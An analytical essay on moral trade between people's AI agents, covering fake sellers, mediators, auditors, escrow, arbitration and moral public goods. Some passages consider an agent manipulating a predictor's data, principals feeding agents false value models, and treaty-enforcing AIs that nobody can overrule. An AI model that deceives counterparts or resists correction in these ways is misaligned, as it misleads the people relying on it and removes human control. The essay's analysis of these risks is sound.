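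Ord expects counterfactual trust to be easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known character. AI agents would mostly look for partners among strangers, and the strangers who reply won't be typical. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 meat-eaters, 30 are about to give up meat. Victoria's agent offers $300 to anyone who will stop for a year. All 30 accept, since they were going to stop anyway, and so do 40 others. About 3 percent of the meat-eaters were already going to stop, but 43 percent of those who accept were, so on average she loses money.

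Donation swaps have the same weakness. Suppose Christopher never cared about gun control and always meant to give his $1,000 to Oxfam. By posing as a gun-control donor, he gets Rebecca to send her $1,000 to Oxfam too. Her campaign loses her gift without the gun-control side losing anything in return. If she had preferred that outcome, she could have given to Oxfam without a swap. On a matching site, anyone who prefers the shared charity to both campaigns can do this by falsely claiming to support one of them.

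### Taking up a habit in order to sell it

Instead of pretending to have a habit, people might acquire one. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals don't matter and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. *Counterfactual Trust* compares such people to a neighbour who announces a second storey that would block your view of the sea, then offers to drop the plan for a fee. You can't tell whether he ever wanted the extra rooms. (If he didn't, his offer is close to a threat.)

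Ord grants that this could destroy a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas, just as insurance loses some value when it makes people careless. But he doesn't think it could make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they strongly believed those offers were doing more harm than good.

We can test this reply with some invented numbers. Suppose vegetarians make 100 genuine deals at $300 each, for a net gain of $200 per deal, or $20,000 in total. Other people start eating meat so that they can be paid to stop, and each eats it for three months before finding a buyer. The buyer pays $300 only to restore what would have happened without the market, and she values the harm from the three months of meat at $125. Each of these sellers therefore costs the vegetarians $425, and if there are more than 47 of them, the vegetarians would be better off with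 no market.

Ord's reply is stronger here than it would be for most markets. Ordinary buyers tend to ignore the harm their purchases do to strangers, but Victoria cares about all farm animals and would count harm to them against her offer. However, she can only do this if she knows about the harm. She can't tell someone who took up meat last spring to attract an offer from Paul, and she has no record of those still waiting for one. By the time she and other vegetarians noticed, some of these people would have come to like meat and would keep eating it after the offers stopped.

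The reply also assumes that the buyers mind the damage. Suppose landowners acquire logging rights so that conservationists will pay them not to log, and evict small farmers in the process. The conservationists may be satisfied with the forest they get and keep paying. Where the reply does hold, it is because the market closes, so Victoria also loses the chance to trade with an honest Paul.

A service could ask sellers to prove that they have long eaten meat. That would keep out people who only pretend to eat it, but it would give anyone who wants to sell a reason to eat meat for a year first. The service could instead accept only people who ate meat before the market opened. Nobody could then qualify by starting now, but the service would exclude everyone who was too young at the time, and its records of past diets would become less useful every year.

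### Predicting what the other side would have done

AI agents might reduce the problem by estimating what Paul would have done without a deal. At a price of $300, Victoria's agent only has to judge whether the chance that he would have changed anyway is below 40 percent. It could start with the share of similar people who give up meat in an ordinary year, then adjust for what Paul buys and reads. For that, it would need access to his records and a model whose probabilities are about right. Older models predicted people's kidney decisions poorly, so an estimate about one person probably won't be very precise.

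A large service could learn more by turning away one willing seller in ten at random and seeing how many of them gave up meat without payment. If 15 percent did, agents could use that as the estimate for everyone who applies. The service would then know whether buyers like Victoria were wasting their money, though it would lose a tenth of its deals and still couldn't tell which sellers were about to change anyway.

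Paul's agent can manipulate a prediction once it knows what data the predictor uses. It could order him steak for a few months and keep vegetarian recipes out of his search history. Prediction also penalises people for being candid. If Paul mentions that a film about slaughterhouses upset him, he seems more likely to change by himself, so he gets a worse offer. This has the odd result that vegetarians make their best offers to people who show no sympathy for animals.

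### Opening the value models to a mediator

Both agents could instead let a neutral mediator inspect their value models and announce only the deal, or that there was none. This would remove one reason for secrecy, since Paul would no longer have to fear what Victoria's agent might do with the truth. But the theorem still applies if confidentiality is the only change, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's hypothetical broker also receives private reports, and Paul's exaggeration works just as well when only the mediator hears it.

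The mediator would have to check that the values are real. The theorem applies because each side's value is private and the other side can't verify it. If the mediator could see that Paul's limit was $300 and Victoria's was $500, it could propose $400, and neither could get a better price by lying.

This requires a mediator that both sides trust. Forethought suggests a trusted third party or, when the stakes are high, a cryptographically secure system with open code. Unlike a profit-seeking broker, the mediator's owner should earn nothing from blocking deals. The mediator also has to verify that Paul's agent really uses the value model it presents, and didn't prepare a separate copy to show the mediator.

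Even the agreed price can reveal a party's limit. If Victoria knows that the mediator always sets the price halfway between the two limits, she can work out from her own limit of $500 and the price of $400 that Paul would have accepted $300. She could use that against him next year. The mediator could hide Paul's limit by varying the price a little at random, though this would be somewhat unfair to whoever gets the worse price.

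Paul can also lie to his own agent. If he says in every interview that meat is one of his greatest pleasures, the agent will conclude that his limit is $450. The mediator will find no deception when it inspects the agent, because the agent believes him. He could even train the agent on an invented diary, or choose a provider whose agents tend to conclude from interviews that their users have strong convictions and would need large payments to compromise. Companies might compete to supply such agents.

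The best protection is probably that a false value model is inconvenient for the person it describes. If Paul exaggerates his taste for steak, and the agent that bargains for him also orders his groceries and books his restaurants, he will get more steak than he wants. This is a version of the bigger game that Forethought's commenter had in mind. This safeguard requires Paul to use one value model for everything, which gives one company a very detailed picture of his life. It also does little to protect trades over matters that never come up in daily life. Someone who pretends to care passionately about developing a distant forest can leave that preference in his value model for years without inconvenience.

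## Checking and enforcing the agreement

Victoria and Paul have settled on $400 for a year without meat, and we can assume that neither was going to change anyway. Each still needs factual trust, Ord's term for confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Someone who buys apples from a neighbour's garden needs very little factual trust, because she sees the apples before she pays and finds out within days if they were bad. Victoria is paying for a year of meals, most of which Paul will eat without her. The benefit goes to animals she will never meet, so she wouldn't notice if they didn't receive it.

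Some moral trades are easier to police than others. Two legislators who swap votes have to trust each other only until both have voted. Rebecca and Christopher can each pay $1,000 to a website that sends all of it to Oxfam, but neither can see whether the other later gives to the old campaign from another account. Victoria can show Paul her donation receipts at the end of the tax year. Paul can't prove to her that he ate no meat, although a single steak would prove that he broke the deal. Agents may therefore steer their principals towards swaps of money, even when a change of behaviour would have been worth more to both.

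### Repeated dealing and deposits

Friends can often take each other's word. For other people, Ord suggests occasional checks, with either side free to end the deal if the other has cheated. Without checks, Victoria and Paul are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would rather keep the deal than have both cheat. Checks turn this into a repeated game, in which a side that cheats today loses the benefits of all later rounds. It helps if neither side knows when the deal will end. If both knew which year was the last, neither would have a reason to perform in it, so neither would have much reason to perform in the year before.

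Paul would give up meat for $300 a year, so if Victoria pays $400, an honest year leaves him $100 better off by his own reckoning. A year of cheating leaves him $400 better off, because the poor get the money and he still eats meat. If Victoria always finds out at the end of the year and stops paying, one year of cheating is worth as much to him as four honest years. If the deal is otherwise equally likely to end after any given year, he does better by staying honest when he expects it to last more than four years on average. If she paid and checked every month instead, it would have to last only more than four months. Frequent checks that take little effort are probably the most useful thing AI agents could add, as long as the checks can detect cheating.

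Ord's other main remedy is escrow. Each side hands a deposit to a neutral third party and forfeits it for breaking the deal. Leaving aside the value of future deals, this works if

deposit × chance of detection > gain from cheating

Cheating would save Paul $300 worth of inconvenience. If Victoria has a 20 percent chance of finding out, his deposit has to be more than $1,500 to deter him. At 5 percent, it has to be more than $6,000. Ord is right that a big enough deposit can deter cheating that is hard to discover, but few people would lock up $6,000 to secure a $400 donation.

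False accusations make this worse. Suppose the check also wrongly flags an honest Paul 2 percent of the time. Cheating then raises his chance of losing the deposit by only 18 points, from 2 to 20 percent, so the deposit must be about $1,667 to deter him, and he loses $33 of it on average even if he never eats meat. If the check catches only 5 percent of cheats, the deposit must be $10,000. An honest Paul would then lose $200 on average, twice what he gains from the deal, so he should refuse to sign.

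Somebody also has to receive the forfeited money. If it goes to Victoria, she has a reason to accuse Paul of breaking the agreement. If it goes to a poverty charity, Paul will hardly mind losing it. It would have to go to a recipient neither of them cares much about.

### Partners who keep promises

Suppose Paul has gone his year without meat and Victoria's $400 is now due. If she is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, she may notice that the money would help more hens than poor people, and that she cares more about the hens. Ord points out that if nobody can enforce the deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that she would be wrong to keep it. Appealing to her conscience wouldn't help, because she would be breaking the deal on moral grounds, not out of greed. Someone who thinks breaking promises is always wrong is a safer partner.

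A consequentialist can foresee this. If Paul expects her to break the deal, he won't make it, and the animals will be worse off. So she has a good reason to bind herself beforehand, for instance by using an agent that developers have trained to honour commitments whatever its principal comes to believe. If the agent controls her donation account, it can pay on the due date even if she has changed her mind about promises. Paul would then be relying on the agent's training instead of Victoria's ethics. The training may be easier to judge, because thousands of other people will have dealt with the same model.

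But an agent can keep only the promises it can carry out itself, and Paul's agent can't stop him from eating a burger. Victoria could also cut off her agent's access to the account the day before the payment. Resisting her would be hard to reconcile with the duty of loyalty that some lawmakers want agents to have. A milder rule would avoid most of this conflict. The agent would follow its principal's instructions, but it would never tell the other side that she had kept a promise she had broken. Paul could still eat the burger, but he couldn't use his agent to hide it.

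### An auditor that reads everything and reports little

A stranger checking on Paul would need his bank statements, grocery orders and restaurant bookings, which he would be foolish to hand over. Forethought proposes an AI auditor for such cases. Victoria and Paul would hire it jointly and agree on what it had to answer, such as whether he bought any meat between January and June. It would go through all his records and ask for any that seemed to be missing. It would then give them both the same report, with its answer and how confident it was that it had seen everything and that nobody had tried to mislead it, and delete his records.

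Paul has to trust that it deletes them, and both have to trust that it runs the program they agreed on. Secure hardware can help with the second. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, an early version of the British funder's programme thesis, describes chips that use a hidden key to prove that genuine hardware has loaded a particular piece of software. These chips are already practical. Programmable cryptography, which can compute on data while it stays encrypted, offers stronger guarantees but is still too slow for many uses. ARIA would use the hardware when little is at stake, and the cryptography when a lot is at stake, provided the computation is light or the users can accept the overhead. In one of its suggested tests, two agents share secrets through hardware that erases everything if their deal falls through.

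None of this shows that the records are complete. If Paul buys a kebab with cash, an auditor that reads every card payment correctly will still report that he ate no meat that year. Forethought considers the technology difficult because the really useful versions have to be extremely reliable, and it suggests that developers start with systems that try to tell real environments from counterfeit ones. It thinks legal audits, company accounts and supply chains might be workable early uses. For moral trade, this suggests starting with organisations. If a university canteen promised to stop serving beef, an auditor could check its invoices and menus, and hundreds of diners would notice if it broke the promise.

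### Arbitration and automatic payment

In August Paul eats prawns at a wedding. He admits it but says prawns aren't meat, so no auditor can settle the matter. In Forethought's sketch of automated arbitration, the software reads the agreement before any dispute arises, asks both sides to confirm its interpretation, and suggests clearer wording. It might therefore have raised the question of prawns in January. If a dispute does arise, the software collects messages and records, interviews both sides, and considers the case from the standpoint of legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party. It then gives a ruling with detailed reasons. The loser can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review or a larger one to involve human auditors, and can ultimately go to court.

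A much narrower version already exists. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for two-party disputes that can be decided from documents alone, with humans involved in every decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that the tool is optional, drafts full awards, and was trained on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases.

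There is no set of 1,500 past rulings on broken vegetarian pledges to train a model on. The rulings of a model trained on other data would reflect that data's assumptions about prawns, and if these implied that prawns can't suffer, the model might classify the wedding incident as trivial. The ruling should depend more on what Victoria thought she was paying for. Forethought also warns that current systems can't reliably handle conflicting digital evidence about physical events, and most disputes about what Paul ate would involve such evidence. A court may also reject the result. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award for relying too much on AI, and the question of how such reliance could be detected in an award with no glaring errors.

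The ruling could also determine where the money goes. Victoria would pay her $400 into escrow at the start, and each month the software would release about $33 to the poverty charity if the auditor's report was clean, or return it to her if it wasn't. Neither side would then risk much more than a month's worth of the deal. Krier accepts that enforcing a small contract can cost more than the contract is worth, and he expects automatic escrow and reputation systems to solve this. Ordinary payment software could already handle the transfers, but it would also act on a false report, so the report's accuracy is still the weak point.

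Agents may eventually write such arrangements themselves. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes an ARIA-funded project on whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and follow their own protocols.

Paul could also sell the same meatless year to five vegetarians, through five agents under five names, and pass all five audits. To prevent this, a service has to know who is behind each agent. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* lists this as one of four things that will decide any dispute between agents. The others are whom the agent acts for, what the parties agreed, and what authority the agent had. Reputation depends on identity too, since a bad record means little to someone who can start again under a new name.

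### Commitments to values

The contract will leave something out, however carefully the two agents write it. Edelman and colleagues suggest that agents built on language models could commit to values as well as to terms. If Paul's agent has committed to sparing animals from suffering on his account, it has some guidance on cases the contract may not cover, such as gelatine, leather shoes or a caterer's mistake. Victoria's agent can also use the stated value to look for other things Paul might do. Edelman and colleagues would have the agents ask whether the agreement is justifiable to each party and to the institutions that enforce it.

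This is still a research proposal. Its proponents leave open how to guarantee that such commitments lead to cooperation, and how to stop an agent from claiming principles it doesn't have. One possible check is white-box access, ARIA's term for letting each agent read the other's code and simulate its behavior. But even if Paul's agent has the principles it claims, Paul can replace it next week with one that has none. Giving up an option is safer than promising not to use it, and ARIA also counts giving one up as a kind of commitment. If Victoria's agent has already given up access to the $400, Paul doesn't need to know anything about its values.

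### Iron-clad contracts

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, but their essay for Forethought only mentions them. The next essay in the series, MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), explains how an AI might enforce a constitution or a treaty. The parties would train an advanced AI to understand the text and to have the goal of enforcing it. They would give it enough power to do so, and store copies in several places so that nobody could easily destroy it. As later versions learned and changed, the parties could reload the original to check that the new ones still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to bringing back Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

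Two countries could bind themselves this way only if every military and police AI in both countries obeyed the treaty, and each country could verify that the other's AIs did. To check, they would have to read an AI's goals from its weights, the numbers set during training. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, but as of 2026 it still depends on future advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

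Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how rival powers might keep a deal to share future resources. Each could install an AI system that would damage its own side if it broke the deal, and let the other side inspect that system. But neither could easily tell whether the other's system would do what its builder claimed. They could also build a joint enforcer, or grow in step so that no single breach would be decisive. The arms treaties SALT and START took a similar approach, using satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. Growing in step works like Victoria's monthly payments, but it fails if one side can secretly build up what it needs to break away.

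Deposits don't help at this scale. If Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists agreed to share the future, whichever camp became more powerful could gain nearly everything by cheating, and it couldn't put up a deposit worth more than that. There might also be no later chance to punish it. Deposits and the threat of punishment therefore fail in the cases where moral trade could achieve the most, which is why much of the optimism about these cases depends on AI that nobody has built yet.

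### What courts will enforce

No court will order Paul to stay vegetarian. Ord compares him to an actor who has signed a contract to make a film. If the actor quits, he won't be forced to perform, but he may have to pay damages. To set damages, a court would have to decide what a year of Paul's vegetarianism was worth to Victoria, so the two of them would do better to agree on a sum in advance. Even then, American courts might refuse to enforce a $1,500 forfeit on a $400 deal, because they generally reject agreed sums that punish a breach instead of compensating for it.

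Long-term promises of money are also hard to enforce. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and the law also restricts signing away income that is already guaranteed. Victoria could probably pledge part of this year's salary, but probably not 1 percent of whatever she earns over the next thirty years, and escrow can't hold money she hasn't earned yet. Most democracies ban the sale of votes outright.

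Ord thinks agreements can rely on custom as well as the courts. If a greengrocer keeps a dollar of your change, the police are unlikely to get it back for you, and it is mainly custom that keeps him honest. Ord hopes that similar customs might develop around moral trade if it became popular, and that the law might then treat each trade as an implicit contract.

Krier wants agents to take over much of what governments do, but he keeps the state as "framework guarantor". If a delivery company's agent agrees to pay residents for driving down their street and the company then refuses to pay, the residents need a court. Victoria needs one too if the escrow provider disappears with her $400. But the state may also be one of the parties. A government that promises to protect a forest in exchange for debt relief can abolish the reserve once the debt is gone, and no higher authority will stop it.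 Krier answers that public records and automated audits would make this more embarrassing. The lender would probably be safer cancelling a little of the debt each year, for as long as the trees are standing.

Obadia's 2026 thesis for ARIA lists enforcement among the costs that AI is "collapsing". The early version said that some kinds of deal can't happen without commitment devices, but it listed those devices, along with agents' identity and legal status, among the things the ARIA programme didn't expect to fund. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme is funding open-source tools for coordination between agents, and its public testing ground should open in early 2027.

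### When a principal changes her mind

Halfway through the year, Victoria reads a book that persuades her that farm animals feel nothing. She certainly owes the $200 for the months that Paul has already gone without meat. It is less clear whether she should have to pay for the remaining months, now that she thinks his going without meat is pointless.

A promise is useful mainly because it still binds people after they stop wanting to keep it. If a change of moral view cancelled the deal, Victoria could claim one whenever she was short of money, and nobody could prove that her views hadn't changed. Courts will release people from contracts because of duress, certain mistakes or grossly unfair terms, but not just because they judged badly. Forethought would allow wider grounds for very large deals, and it distinguishes an error that someone could have seen at the time from mere regret about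 how things turned out. A moral conversion doesn't fit either description very well. Victoria now thinks her old reasoning was wrong, but every convert thinks that, so a rule that released her would release every other convert too.

What the promise requires also matters. Having to act against one's conscience is much worse than having to pay for something useless. If Paul joined a religion that required him to eat lamb at a festival, holding him to the diet he promised would be hard to defend.

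The original Victoria and Paul avoided the problem by letting either side leave at any time. That suits friends, but a partner who has made long-term plans may want some protection, such as an exit fee. The whole year is worth $500 to Victoria and costs Paul $300, so each still has $50 to gain with six months left. Whoever leaves could therefore have to pay the other $50, or give it to a cause the other chooses.

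If Victoria now values the remaining six months at nothing, she will pay $50 to leave rather than $200 to stay. She will leave whenever she values those months at less than $150, which is what they cost Paul. Paul will leave if they have come to cost him more than $250, which is what they were worth to Victoria. So the deal ends only when continuing it would cost one side more than the other would gain, and the side that didn't leave is no worse off than if the deal had run its full term. Nobody has to judge whether a change of view is sincere, because the fee for leaving is the same either way.

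The exit fee depends on what the deal is worth to each side, and both have a reason to exaggerate that, so the agents should set the fee before they sign. They could lower it each month as the year runs out. The fee would also help if Paul came to care about animals. He would then give up meat without getting anything in return, so if Victoria found out, she could pay $50 to leave the deal and still get what she wanted.

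Some changes of view come from evidence that both sides could accept. Forethought describes people whose deal depends on a moral or theoretical question, such as which theory of consciousness is right. They agree on a future AI model from a developer they both trust, the wording of the question, and the date for asking it. They then accept the model's answer, or cancel the deal if it can't reach one. Victoria and Paul could use this method to reduce her payments if the model concluded that chickens aren't conscious. But they would have to bargain over the model and the wording, and each would prefer a model that favored their own view.

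For agreements that last decades, Forethought suggests expiry dates and renegotiation in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whoever is stronger at the time of the review will get better terms, so both sides may spend the years before it trying to become stronger. Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, perhaps to a tenth of their eventual claim on future resources.

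An exit fee is little use when a deal's effects can't be undone. If the welfarists agree to let a habitat disappear and later decide that it was precious, no payment will bring it back, so such deals call for much more caution at the start. So does a contract enforced by an AI that neither side can overrule. MacAskill thinks both parties might want treaties enforced this way, though not necessarily permanent ones. They would have to write the exit terms into the treaty before switching the enforcer on, since it would presumably treat any later attempt to add them as a breach.

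## Paying for goods that many people value morally

Most of the deals described so far have two sides, each doing something the other particularly wants. Another kind of trade requires many participants, each of whom gives up something only they value and contributes to something they all value a little.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor describe an extreme case in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). A million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Each owner values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so they all choose the simulations.

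Suppose a million people each own a galaxy of simulations, which is worth 1,000 points to its owner and nothing to the others. A galaxy of happy civilisations would be worth 1 point to each person. If everyone switches to happy civilisations, each person gives up 1,000 points and gets 1,000,000, which is a thousand times better by her own standards, even though she is as selfish as before. With a thousand people the trade would only break even, and a smaller group would do better to keep its simulations.

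Unlike a trade based on a hybrid good, this one needs only a single thing that everyone values slightly. It fits Ord's definition of moral trade a little awkwardly, because it depends more on people's shared values than on their differences. His closest example is Mary and Susan, who hold the same moral theory but each put their own family first.

### An old argument for taxes

The happy civilisations are a moral public good, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the free-market economist Milton Friedman described the problem with paying for such goods. Poverty distressed him, so he benefited from its relief just as much when somebody else paid. He thought people might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", and might give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a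 small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one. Friedman accepted this as a reason for the government to put a floor under everyone's income, though he regretted the compulsion.

Hochman and Rodgers (1969) formalized the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Up to a point, moving money from Mutt to Jeff makes both better off, and we can see this without comparing their happiness. If there were only the two of them, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money. When there are many people like Mutt, each can leave the giving to the others, so they "choose to compel themselves" through taxes.

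The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the idea its current name in *Moral public goods* (2020). He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about herself. She therefore values giving a dollar to a peasant only a hundredth as much as keeping it. But a tax of one dollar on every noble would raise $1,000 for the peasants, which she values ten times as much as the dollar she pays. She can therefore refuse to give on her own and still vote for the tax without being inconsistent.

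One reader objected that some people are much more generous than others, so whenever a majority favours redistribution, the most generous quarter could probably fund it themselves. But a noble in this kingdom already favours the tax, and she would have to care a hundred times more about the peasants before she gave anything on her own. In a country with many millions of taxpayers, the gap between caring enough to support a tax and caring enough to give alone is far wider.

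A harder objection to answer is that governments have worked together on pollution and disease but so little on foreign aid, which is odd if people really want a world without extreme poverty. (Most donor countries miss the international target of 0.7 percent of national income.) Perhaps many donors mainly want to be seen giving, or to feel that they have helped. Only the giver gets that feeling, so a deal in which everybody pays wouldn't offer donors much more of it.

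### From no funding to nearly all of it

Forethought's fuller model has 10 billion people who share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. They can spend it on basics such as food and shelter, on a private project that nobody else values, or on a shared good. Each person's satisfaction is

√(her basics) + 0.025 × (her private project) + 0.000000000005 × (everyone's spending on the shared good)

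with all spending in dollars. The first few dollars of basics matter a great deal, and later ones matter less and less. After $400, another dollar of basics adds 0.025, the same as a dollar for the private project, so she puts the remaining $9,600 into the project. A dollar for the shared good adds 5 billion times less than that, so nobody buys any.

Suppose everyone agrees to match whatever she spends on the shared good. Each dollar she spends on it then brings in $10 billion, which adds 0.05 to her satisfaction. That is twice what a dollar spent on the private project adds, so she drops the project. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, where another dollar on basics would also add 0.05, and spends $9,900 on the shared good.

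| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Acting together raises each person's score from 260 to 505, which is slightly less than double and far less than the thousandfold gain with the galaxies. The gain is smaller because 10 billion people are only twice the 5 billion needed to break even, while a million galaxy owners were a thousand times the number needed. With 4 billion people, a matched dollar would add only 0.02, and the shared good would again get nothing.

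The size of the gain depends heavily on how strongly people value their private aims relative to shared goods, and nobody knows this ratio. Forethought considers a ratio of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. It concludes that power should be spread widely, since a lone ruler has nobody to match her spending. It also suggests that how much people care about shared goods may matter less than which goods they value in common, because even a slight concern can redirect nearly all their money.

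### Why each agent would let the others pay

Suppose Nora is one of the 10 billion people, and her agent is deciding whether she should pay her $9,900 or spend it on her private project. These are her scores.

| | Nora pays | Nora doesn't pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone else pays | 505 | 755 |
| Nobody else pays | 10 | 260 |

Whatever the others do, Nora is 250 points better off if she doesn't pay. Her $9,900 adds only about 0.00000005 points to her score through the shared good, because it is a tiny part of the total. An agent that serves her faithfully will therefore keep her money, which economists call free riding. Everyone else's agent does the same calculation, so they all end up with 260 points when they could have had 505.

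Free riding was much less of a problem for Victoria and Paul, because if she refused to pay, he would go on eating meat and she wouldn't get what she wanted. Even lighthouses, a standard example of a public good, could be paid for partly through harbour fees, since ships had to use the harbour to get the full benefit. But Nora gets the full benefit of a happy civilisation in a distant galaxy just by knowing it exists, so nobody can withhold it from her.

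Cheap negotiation doesn't change these scores. Krier's agents could find all 10 billion people and draft a contract for pennies, and an incorruptible enforcer could hold every signatory to it, but Nora would still do best by not signing. Honesty isn't enough either, because Nora would still prefer 755 to 505 if a mediator read every value model and found that everybody wants the shared good. Forethought was at first optimistic that superintelligence would make voluntary contracts work here, but then found the problem surprisingly hard to escape.

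### Contracts that need enough signatures

An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by taking effect only if enough people sign it. If too few sign, nobody pays. The strictest version requires everyone who wants the good to sign, which removes the temptation to free ride, because Nora can no longer have the good without paying. But a single refusal, whether from stubbornness or a mistaken model of someone's values, cancels the deal. If a million people each sign with a probability of 99.9999 percent, the contract has only about a 37 percent chance of taking effect.

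A lower threshold allows for a few refusals, but it brings the temptation back. Forethought models 1,000 people who each value a dollar of the shared good at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. The resulting $900 is worth $9 to everybody, so those who signed come out $8 ahead and those who didn't come out $9 ahead. (For simplicity, any money beyond $900 does no good.)

Nora's signature matters only if exactly 899 others sign. Then it earns her $8. If 900 or more others sign, she has wasted a dollar, and if fewer than 899 do, her signature has no effect. She is indifferent about signing when

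8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign)

Everyone signing can't be a stable outcome, because any one person could then drop out and save a dollar. In the outcome Forethought examines, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent, so the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

Very large gains can overcome this. If 100 million people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at a tenth of a cent, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. If they value it at a thousandth of a cent, the contract almost never succeeds, even though success would give each of them a $900 benefit for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001 percent, though its equation seems to give about 0.1 percent.

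In this model, everyone decides at once without knowing what the others will do. Agents could instead watch the signatures come in, but then each would have a reason to wait and see whether its own was needed. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds and thinks one of them might work. It cites a 2010 proof by the economists Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-round scheme, no voluntary version can guarantee that everyone contributes to such a good. The proof does not cover other schemes, including those with several rounds.

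Other designs have similar problems. A dominant assurance contract pays signers a little if the deal fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive but doesn't change Nora's main hope, which is that the deal will succeed without her. Quadratic funding, which Christiano likes, attracts donors by matching their gifts from a separate pot of money. Somebody has to fund that pot, and Forethought can't see who would, other than a government that taxes people.

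### Changing one's values to avoid paying

AI agents might make the strictest contract workable if a mediator knew exactly what everyone valued and every agent reliably accepted any deal that helped its principal. The mediator could then offer the contract only to people who would gain from it, and all of them would sign.

But Nora can anticipate this. If she stops caring about the shared good before the mediator draws up its list, the mediator will leave her off because she would refuse. The others will still fund the good she used to care about. Forethought thinks future technology might let people change their own values in this way. Since everyone who cares about the good has the same reason to do this, they might all stop caring, and then nobody would fund it.

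With AI agents, Nora may not need such technology. She could keep her convictions and edit the value model that her agent shows the mediator. Unlike Paul's exaggerated taste for steak, this lie wouldn't inconvenience her.

The mediator could announce that it will include everyone who has ever cared about the good, and check their histories. If Nora then altered her values, the change would backfire, because she would refuse to sign and the deal would collapse. But the mediator has to commit to this policy before Nora alters her values, so each side has a reason to move first. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, MacAskill said that designing a system of trade that doesn't reward people for pretending or modifying themselves is still a substantial project.

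### Norms and taxes

Social norms already lead people to fund some shared goods. Christiano thinks people often give to the poor in the same spirit as they contribute to a local park, even though each gift changes very little. But Forethought expects social pressure to work best in groups of hundreds or perhaps thousands, far fewer people than these trades need. Norms may also favour arbitrary causes, and they are hard to renegotiate if they are too demanding or the punishments are too harsh.

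AI agents could perhaps enforce a norm of paying, even among strangers, by refusing to do other business with anyone who hasn't paid. But an agent that refuses a profitable deal loses its principal the profit, while everybody benefits from the punishment. Each agent would therefore prefer to leave the punishing to others, which is another form of free riding.

Taxation works because Nora can't opt out. In the model, a tax of $9,900 per person would fully fund the shared good, and everyone would vote for it. Forethought currently thinks this is the best approach. It recommends spreading power widely while keeping one or a few governments that can tax people for the goods they vote for. A future with millions of independent states, or one in which individuals fully control their own galaxies, would lose most of the gains.

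A real tax also falls on people who don't want the good it funds. Hochman and Rodgers admitted that a uniform tax would miss their ideal, because some richer people don't care about poorer people at all. Friedman worried that a majority might stop taxing itself to help the poor and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit. Goods that only a minority cares about can also go unfunded. AI agents could help by reporting what their principals value, so that only those who wanted a good would pay for it. But if the tax bill depended on the report, an agent would have an incentive to report that its principal wanted nothing.

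Governments also have little power to tax people in other countries. Christiano supposes that everyone in rich countries cares equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country, acting alone, might then spend 10 percent of its redistribution abroad, although everyone would prefer a treaty that committed every country to 50 percent. The governments are in the same position as the nobles, with no higher authority to tax them.

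### Correlated decisions

Forethought also suggests that some people might pay without any enforcement, because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain enormous numbers of beings who make decisions in much the way Nora does. She can't influence them, but if she pays for the shared good, that is evidence that they will too, so she can expect a vast number of other contributions alongside hers. She can't expect to free ride, because if she keeps her money, they probably keep theirs. Even a ruler who owned the whole Earth would have this reason to pay. The argument assumes that such beings exist, that enough of them want the same shared good, and that their choices are correlated with hers, though Forethought thinks a correlation of 1 percent could be enough. Nora must also treat evidence about what distant strangers will do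 as a reason to act, since someone who counts only what her choice causes will keep her money. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree among themselves about how large the effect would be, because beings who decide as Nora does may also tend to share her private aims.

### When coordination doesn't help, or funds the wrong thing

Many people don't seem to buy more of a shared good when it becomes cheaper, although the models so far assume they do. When they learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely move much more of their budget to charity. Forethought compares such a person to two bargainers, one selfish and one altruistic, who have settled on fixed shares of her income. If Nora always gives 5 percent of her income, an agreement to match her spending won't change how much she gives, whether each of her dollars brings in one dollar or 10 billion.

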